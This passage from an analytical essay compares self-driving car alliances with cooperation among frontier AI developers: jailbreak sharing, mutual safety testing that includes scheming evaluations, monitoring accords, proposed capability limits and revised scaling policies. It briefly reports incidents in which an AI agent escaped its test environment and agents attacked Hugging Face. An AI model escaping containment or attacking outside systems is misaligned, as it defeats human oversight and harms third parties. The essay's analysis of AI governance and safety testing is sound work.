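- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in making biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

A company gives up little by reporting a jailbreak to its rivals. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and each company fixes its own models, so they don't have to combine their technology. The members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the agreement to develop shared guidance on prompts that could be used for either legitimate research or an attack.

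It is hard to tell how much the Forum's members share. The progress update gives no figures and mentions no minimum contribution, penalty or notice period. A member could therefore stop contributing without formally leaving, and outsiders would probably not notice. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

In a 12 May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that governments should not confuse this kind of exchange with incident reporting. Sharing is voluntary and can be informal, so a developer might brief an agency on test results it does not yet fully understand, whereas an incident report is a formal notification. The Forum has an interest in keeping its own scheme voluntary, but the distinction is sensible, because companies that expect to be punished for early and uncertain findings will probably keep them to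 themselves.

Members also use the Forum to protect their revenue. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI share information through it about rivals that copy their models by distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs). This gives them a commercial reason, as well as a safety one, to keep using the Forum.

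### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model, such as filters, because these would have blocked the tests. OpenAI accessed Claude through the public interface that paying customers use.

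OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

| Area | What the tests measured | Result for the Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model obeys its developer when a user tries to override the developer's instructions | As good as OpenAI's best models or slightly better; both kept a secret password in every trial of one test |
| Jailbreaking | Whether its trained-in safeguards withstand trick prompts | Weaker than o3 and o4-mini |
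| Hallucination | Whether it invents facts when it cannot look them up | Refused up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more |
| Scheming | Whether it deceives people in situations built to tempt it | Sonnet 4 was among the two best, with o3; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off |

In Anthropic's tests, o3 was robust, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were noticeably more likely to help simulated users who wanted to do harm. OpenAI accepted that its models could do better on this.

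These results are not a reliable ranking of the two companies. In one test, people had searched for prompts that defeated particular OpenAI models, and the testers replayed those prompts to Claude. Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody looked for, so its good score probably overstates its resistance to attack. Automatic graders also made mistakes, and one apparent gap in jailbreaking disappeared after OpenAI accounted for those mistakes.

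The exercise did show that two close rivals could test each other's models with little effort or commercial risk. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, and it had replaced its tested models with GPT-5 by the time the results came out. The companies' relations were not otherwise friendly. Wired reported that same summer that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said that access for safety testing would continue.

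OpenAI wrote of "future iterations", but it is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise. Anthropic has since turned to outside evaluators who work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as a commitment Anthropic made alone. Such evaluators can see unreleased models and internal data that a competitor could not, so this may be the better way to find serious problems.

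### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards.

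The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly. Each company carries out the controls separately, so if one lost interest, the others' costs would not rise the way Volkswagen's did when Ford left Argo. But the others might learn of it late, or not at all.

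### Common technical standards

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. AI agents carry out tasks by using other software, and the new foundation looks after standards for connecting them to that software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block each contributed a project, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were among the other early backers.

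Anthropic's contribution, the Model Context Protocol, is the most important. It is a common format that lets an AI application look up what an outside tool can do and then use it. Suppose that 10 AI applications each need to work with 200 tools, such as calendars, databases and code editors. Developers might have to write 2,000 separate connectors (10 × 200) without a standard, but with the protocol they only need to add support once to each application and each tool, or 210 times in total.

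Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google both adopted it the following spring, so it was in wide use before the foundation existed. Moving it to a neutral host reassured competitors that Anthropic could not change the rules to suit itself. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for a text file that tells coding agents how to build and test a project, and Block contributed an open-source agent called goose.

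This is the closest thing in AI to S-CORE. Users choose a model for what it can do, and hardly ever for the format it uses to get a date from a calendar. The software is also open source, so a company that stopped paying could keep using it, and the remaining members could keep developing it.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's funding of OpenAI is the closest parallel to a carmaker funding a self-driving developer. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gained the right to use OpenAI's models in its products, as Ford expected to use Argo's driving system in its vehicles.

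The contract also had a clause that no carmaker's had. Microsoft would lose its rights to the new technology if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had also tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit.

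The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was meant to keep the most powerful systems out of one company's commercial control. But the better OpenAI's technology became, the sooner Microsoft might lose access to it. The uncertain definition of AGI mattered little in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. By 2025 both companies had to consider that the clause might take effect during the contract, and they rewrote the terms twice within six months.

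| Term | Before October 2025 | Agreement of 28 October 2025 | Agreement of 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's choice of cloud | Exclusively Microsoft until January 2025, then Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal, but developers' access to the models stayed exclusive to Microsoft until AGI | Any provider, with Microsoft still the main one |
| Microsoft's licence | Until 2030, excluding AGI | Exclusive, until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
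| Who declares AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | No longer affects the payments |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20 per cent of revenue | The same, until the panel confirmed AGI | The same rate until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its revenue from OpenAI's models | A share | None |

In October 2025 Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI's reorganised business and became free to pursue AGI alone or with others. OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft.

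On 27 February 2026, the companies jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. Two months later, the payments had become "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a programmer who compared the successive announcements, took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, as did Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft for its customers.

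Between those dates, OpenAI had gained a better alternative to relying on Microsoft. Amazon said in February that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. OpenAI needed more computing power than one supplier might provide, and many business customers already bought their cloud services from Amazon. Exclusivity had become a burden for OpenAI, much as Uber's exclusive access in Austin and Atlanta had for Waymo.

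OpenAI, unlike Waymo, could change the terms before its contract ran out because each side had something to trade. Under the old terms, Microsoft's income could have grown without limit or stopped when a panel confirmed AGI. If the cap were $60 billion, an invented figure, OpenAI would reach it at 20 per cent after earning $300 billion and would keep everything it earned after that. Microsoft gave up any payments above the cap but no longer had to worry that a technical breakthrough would end the payments early. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the companies did not disclose the real cap.

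Microsoft also receives money from OpenAI, whereas Argo and Cruise used up their owners' cash and had almost no customers. OpenAI has tens of millions of paying subscribers and spends much of the proceeds with Microsoft. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, as Prior (2026) reported from Microsoft's annual filing. From July to September, the figure was $10 billion, nearly 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft is therefore far less likely than Ford was to end the partnership to save cash.

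But the revenue may be a weaker tie than it looks. Microsoft does not say how much of the revenue is profit, and it has to build data centres to earn it. At the end of June OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion, about as much as it had paid in an average quarter of that year. If OpenAI's sales fell short, Microsoft would lose both as an investor and as OpenAI's largest supplier.

Microsoft and OpenAI also increasingly compete. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes how Microsoft was building its own frontier models by June 2026. In November 2025, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and Anthropic had promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Google, which trains the Gemini models, also owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips. Carmakers usually backed one self-driving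 developer at a time, but the large cloud companies hold stakes in several AI developers, so they can lose faith in one and still have a place in the market.

### Building one model together

BMW and Daimler attempted the equivalent of two frontier developers pooling their engineers and money to train a single model. The best-known recent deals are different. In January 2026, for example, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini. This is a supply deal, in which Google builds the technology and Apple adapts it.

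A coalition that Nvidia announced in March 2026 comes closer. Nvidia and several smaller developers planned to produce open models that anyone may download, starting with a base model developed by Nvidia and the French company Mistral. Both companies develop models, but Nvidia earns most of its money from chips and benefits when other companies have good models to run on them. It therefore gives up less by sharing than a company that depends on its models for income.

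There may be other joint projects that companies have not announced, so it is hard to say how rare they are. But leading developers have strong reasons to avoid them. Engineers cannot simply join two finished models, because each model's knowledge is spread across billions of numbers that have no meaning in a separately trained model. The partners would have to start a new training run, with one set of data, one design and one team in charge.

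Pooling computers would be easy, since either partner could pay for more. Sharing knowledge of how to train models well would be harder, because it would give a rival an important advantage.

Anthropic guards this knowledge even when outsiders are only checking its work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

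### Proposals to limit capability

In November 2026 OpenAI went further than sharing information when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

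They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI wants shared rules because caution puts a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

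OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a lower score means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25 per cent has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens.

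Perplexity takes little compute to measure and gives one number, which suits an agreement. But companies would have to measure it in the same way, on text that none of their models had trained on. They would also need a common unit, because models divide text into tokens differently. If model A splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and model B splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4, model B has the higher perplexity (about 11 against 7.4) but the lower total loss (480 against 500), so it predicted the passage better. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters in the passage would give a comparable score.

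Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, offered to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, which laboratories rarely disclose. He also raised three objections to using loss as the limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, describes them in detail.

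His most convincing objection is that the measure misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes next, when developers reward the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

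A developer could also cheat by adjusting training so that the loss looked worse without making the finished model any weaker. And if only pretraining counted, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

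| | OpenAI (Pachocki, Altman and Brockman) | Anthropic (Kaplan and Amodei) |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | Stay below a common limit until safeguards reach an agreed standard | Avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and slow down enough to build it safely |
| What to measure | Perplexity, with other measures | Loss, plus the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research |
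| Who would set the rules | Developers by agreement, with society deciding how far AI should go | Mainly legislation, with voluntary steps until then |
| Still open | The first limit, who checks, and what happens to a company that breaks the rules | How to combine the measures into a limit |

Kaplan's list is harder to game, but it would be harder to agree on. His last measure, the speed-up in AI research, depends on the sort of evidence that Anthropic had METR redact, and rivals could not check it themselves. An evaluator that sees each company's data and publishes only whether the company has passed a limit could get around this problem, much like the clean teams that companies use before a merger.

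As of early December 2026, no laboratories have agreed to a common capability limit. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that the pace of development needs some restraint, and they are discussing how to measure it.

### Competition law

Competition law already shapes what developers share. Lawyers helped the Frontier Model Forum define its agreement, and the Forum says its system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust rules. Exchanging jailbreaks is fairly safe because it reveals nothing to a rival about future prices or products. Discussing release dates would be much riskier, as it was for BMW and Daimler's engineers.

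A limit on capability raises the most serious antitrust problem, because the companies would be agreeing not to make their products better. The carmakers fined in the AdBlue case had made roughly this kind of agreement, though theirs meant dirtier air and a capability limit is supposed to protect the public. EU law can exempt an agreement if the companies prove that its benefits outweigh the harm to competition.

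American courts could be less receptive to the safety argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI laboratories could argue that their case is different, for example because customers will not buy AI they cannot trust, but they would be taking a considerable risk. A president's support, as in the White House accord, does not exempt them from antitrust law.

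Kaplan says laboratories could adopt Pachocki's idea "individually", and that word matters legally. A company may decide by itself to hold back a model, but if several do so after reaching an understanding, a court can treat that as an agreement even if nobody signed anything. The kind of law Amodei proposes would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey a legal limit do not need to agree on one. American courts generally protect competitors who lobby the government together, so OpenAI and Anthropic could campaign jointly for legal limits that they might not be allowed to set between themselves.

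## What the self-driving record predicts for AI developers

Four causes of breakup recur across the self-driving alliances: the cost of merging two programmes, one owner's power to cut off funding, better alternatives outside the alliance, and changing expectations. AI developers would face all four if they built a model together, but hardly any if they only exchanged information about jailbreaks.

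| Kind of AI cooperation | Integration cost | Money a partner can withdraw | Alternatives | Effect of an expectation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety information and tests | Low | Almost none | Outside evaluators | Weak |
| Technical standards | Low | Small contributions | Poor | Weak |
| Money and computing | Falls mostly on a partner that switches | Very large | Good for both sides | Strong in both directions |
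| Building one model together | High | Very large | Good for any leading developer | Strong in both directions |
| Limits on capability | The work of agreeing on a measure | None | Racing ahead | Strong when prospects rise |

BMW and Daimler ended their alliance before they had built anything because integrating their work would have cost too much. Two AI developers training a single model would face a similar problem. In computing deals, the cost of integration can instead keep partners together. OpenAI, for example, would presumably have to adapt some of its software before moving work from Microsoft's hardware to Amazon's chips. In an agreement to limit AI capabilities, the closest equivalent to integration is agreeing on a common way to measure those capabilities. Unlike BMW and Daimler, OpenAI and Anthropic are arguing about this problem before they sign anything.

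Control of funding mattered most at Argo and Cruise, which depended on their owners for cash. An agreement to limit AI capabilities has no shared budget, so one developer's departure would not raise the others' costs the way Ford's departure from Argo raised Volkswagen's. The remaining members would still lose customers to the developer that left, and their restraint would do less for safety because the public would still face the risk from that developer's unrestricted model.

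Outside options are the main threat to the deal between Microsoft and OpenAI, since each now has other partners and Microsoft trains its own models. They are little threat to a standard like the Model Context Protocol, because if a developer wrote its own format, its agents would not work with everyone else's tools. The threat to testing exchanges between competitors is somewhere between these. Developers can hire independent evaluators instead of asking a rival, and Anthropic already has, so these exchanges may fade even if outside scrutiny grows.

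### When expectations fall and when they rise

Most of the car alliances ended after expectations fell. In AI, a similar fall would hurt the computing deals most. OpenAI expects to pay for its purchases from Microsoft out of revenue and new investment, and both would shrink in a downturn. Microsoft would probably renegotiate rather than let its largest AI customer fail. A capability limit would be easy to keep then but of little use, because no developer would be close to reaching it.

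Rising expectations for a technology make a private lead worth more, which is why Waymo wants Uber's riders for itself. In AI, the same expectations can make a developer both more eager to get ahead and more worried about what it is building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives faster progress since the summer as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Good news about self-driving gave nobody a reason to slow down, because those systems generally become safer as they improve.

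So far the worry has produced much agreement in principle. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call within hours. Rod Trent, a blogger, is unimpressed because he thinks slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there from competition.

Whether he is right depends on the kind of limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has a capability of 100, a follower has 80, and each normally gains 20 a year. With a fixed ceiling of 100, the leader has to wait and the follower catches up within a year. With a speed limit that halves everyone's pace, the gap stays at 20. A fixed ceiling sets the leader back most and so gives it the stronger reason to leave, as Waymo did. A speed limit suits the leader but would tempt followers to break it. Under OpenAI's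 proposal for rising ceilings, a leader with good safeguards could move up quickly, but it would have to convince its rivals that the safeguards were good.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some AI developers have written down what they will do if a competitor gets ahead or behaves badly. These promises are useful evidence because the companies made them when such situations seemed remote, and some of those situations are now close.

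The oldest such commitment is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

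The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company has begun to describe cooperation differently. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the arrangements meant to give the company good incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat it. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is looser than the clause, since OpenAI would pause alongside others but remain a developer.

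OpenAI would also have great difficulty carrying out the original promise. It would have to forecast a rival's chances, decide whether the rival shares its values, and settle on a definition of AGI, and it has a strong commercial reason to conclude that the time to assist has not come. Assisting the other project would then bring integration costs that the Charter does not mention and raise hard questions of competition law. OpenAI and Microsoft stripped their own AGI clause of its effect once it looked as if it might apply. OpenAI will probably treat the Charter clause in much the same way, though it may just leave it unused.

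A second provision deals with careless rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases dangerous models. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to say that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

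Fortune (2025) reported the provision among the criticisms of the new framework. The conditions are sensible as far as they go, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. If several companies adopted the same rule, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the most careless developer. OpenAI has since published a separate governance framework for new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing its most serious risks. The law may therefore limit how far OpenAI could adjust its safeguards.

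### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic made the largest change. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.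 Anthropic says this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for, so it changed its promise because of a forecast about its rivals rather than anything they had done.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. No single company could provide some of the security it might need, and the research organisation RAND had called the highest security level "currently not possible".

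Three commitments still depend on competitors. They were in version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
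| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table omits the middle case, where some competitors are close behind and not all of them are careful, which is also the most likely one. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in its amended filing for a stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic uses that threshold to define "highly capable", so the capability of its own model no longer prevents the delays from applying. Whether they apply now depends on its rivals, and Anthropic is unlikely to have clear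 evidence either that nobody is close behind or that everybody is safe.

Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company is basically abandoning hard commitments and will release a model whenever its own arguments satisfy it. An Anthropic employee replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee is right about the text, but a company that drops a public promise faces the embarrassment of explaining itself at the time, and Anthropic has now avoided much of that in advance.

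Nevertheless, Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that it did so to improve security and alignment, not in response to a particular incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, puts the start of pre-training in January at the earliest. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also stopped the general release of new advanced models.

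These steps show roughly how much restraint a company will accept on its own. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait by itself, about a fifth as long. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of each measure with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

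| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimated that the six-week training delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All the figures are medians of wide ranges and depend on his group's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research. The ratio between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants everyone to do doesn't depend on those assumptions.

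### Two theories of racing and cooperation

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models why developers might neglect safety when they race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the teams' enmity, or how much they mind losing to each other.

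Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing raises its payoff by e × s. The cut lowers its payoff by δ whenever it wins, which happens one time in n. These effects balance when s = μ/(ne), so teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or more enmity. If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e). If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. In every case s is capped at 1.

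With e at 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is as follows:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With three teams and half the enmity, the risks fall to 0, 25 and 32 per cent. In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind can work out exactly how much caution it must give up to win.

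OpenAI's Charter clause is in effect a promise of low enmity, because OpenAI commits to treating another project's success as its own. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead resembles the formula Δ/e (lead divided by enmity), in which a leader uses its lead to work on safety and a narrow lead leaves little room for it.

The finding about information weakens the case for developers publishing more about their progress, as Jared Kaplan did with Anthropic's loss figures. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Developers that want to keep to a common limit need a way to check on each other, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any such commitment. If the evaluators published only a pass or a fail, nobody would learn who was narrowly behind.

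The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, but several companies now sell models of similar quality, and a company that comes second this year can lead the next. Safety can also help a company compete. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals become interested in it when they learn why they lost a candidate. He admits that this approach works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into both the race to build better models and the race to adopt responsible practices, and that this isn't worthwhile if Anthropic's idea of good practice is still far from good enough.

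Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which each company wants all companies to be careful but fears being careful alone. They identify five conditions that make cooperation easier: high trust that others will cooperate, a large shared benefit from cooperating, a small loss from cooperating when others do not, little advantage from breaking an agreement, and a large shared loss if everyone breaks it.

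An invented example shows how the conditions interact. Two developers agree on a safety measure. Each gets 6 if both keep the agreement and 2 if both break it. If only one keeps it, that company gets −4 and the other gets 5. If p is the chance that the rival will keep the agreement, a developer gets an average of 6p − 4(1 − p) by keeping it and 5p + 2(1 − p) by breaking it. Keeping it is better only if p is above 6/7, about 86 per cent.

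| Change to the example | Trust needed to keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Shared benefit rises from 6 to 9 | 60% |
| Exposure falls from −4 to 0 | 67% |
| Shared loss worsens from 2 to −2 | 67% |
| Advantage of breaking it falls from 5 to 2 | 60% |
| Advantage of breaking it rises from 5 to 8 | No level is enough |

Exchanges of jailbreaks do well on this list because a company that shares one and gets nothing back loses very little. A capability limit does badly because a company that is the only one to keep it risks a lot, and the advantage of breaking it grows as the technology improves. The shared loss may grow too, and Amodei's case for slowing down depends on developers believing that it does. But in the example, fear of the shared loss helps only while the advantage of breaking the agreement is smaller than the benefit of keeping it. Once the advantage is larger, trust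 is not enough, and the agreement needs a law or a penalty.

### Where the analogy is weak

Car alliances shared the cost of a product, while most AI agreements share knowledge about safety or restrain a race. Argo and the BMW–Daimler alliance are therefore weak guides to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have nothing to merge and little to fund. HERE and the safety white paper are better comparisons, and they lasted. Argo and BMW–Daimler are more relevant to capability limits, because a developer that accepts limits gives up sales and research, and it gives up the most when its prospects are best. They are also more relevant to the Microsoft–OpenAI deal, which does share the cost of a product.

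The self-driving record also offers little evidence about what happens when partners' expectations rise, as AI developers' expectations are rising now. Only two pairs, GM and Lyft and Waymo and Uber, separated for that reason. The explanation for GM and Lyft is an inference, and Waymo and Uber were sharing customers, not building anything together. The prediction that leaders will leave when prospects rise therefore depends more on the worked examples than on the self-driving cases.

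When Argo closed, its owners and employees bore most of the loss, but the collapse of an agreement to limit dangerous AI could hurt people outside the agreement. Suppose that exceeding the limit early would earn a developer an extra $4 billion and add a 2 per cent chance of a disaster costing the developer $50 billion and everyone else $1,000 billion. The developer's expected loss is $1 billion, so it would come out $3 billion ahead, while everyone else's expected loss is $20 billion. Companies left to themselves would therefore break such agreements too readily, so the self-driving record is, if anything, too optimistic a guide to cooperation between AI developers.

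AI developers share some of the damage from one another's accidents, perhaps more than the car companies did. Waymo kept expanding after Cruise's accident in 2023. By contrast, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own. One reason was that similar, milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

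Harm to outsiders also gives governments a reason to step in, whereas no government was going to require Ford by law to stay in Argo. A legal limit would remove developers' option of ignoring it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that leading developers and the US government settled in August 2026 on a voluntary framework for the government to review frontier models. The White House accord followed in September, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

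This is the best reason to expect AI agreements to do better than the car alliances, but governments change their expectations too. In February Anthropic complained that Washington had little interest in safety, and seven months later the president signed a safety accord. Policy could shift back as quickly. A national law also would not bind developers abroad. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he expects this would require an international agreement.

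Finally, leading AI developers can raise their own money. Argo could not find any new investors in 2022, whereas Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81 billion, more than ten times Ford and Volkswagen's valuation of Argo. A developer with that much money is unlikely to close because one partner loses interest. But it can leave a partnership more easily, and it can keep raising money only while investors' expectations stay high. Ample capital may at least help a developer afford restraint. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when new shareholders might have been expected to object most.

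### Five predictions

The following forecasts assume that no government makes the arrangement in question compulsory.

1. Exchanges of safety information will outlast joint model building. At the end of 2028, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement will still be running with at least four of its six members, and no two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI will be training their main models together. The prediction fails if the agreement lapses or loses three members, or if two of those developers release a joint main model and begin work on its successor.

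2. A voluntary ceiling on capability will not hold back the leader for long. If developers agree on one, a signatory will leave it, break it or have it raised without the promised safeguards within six months of its first delaying a finished model. Two or more leading developers each holding back a finished model for longer than that, under an unchanged ceiling, would refute this. It is the least certain of the five, because a serious accident could make the shared danger far more vivid than anything in the car industry.

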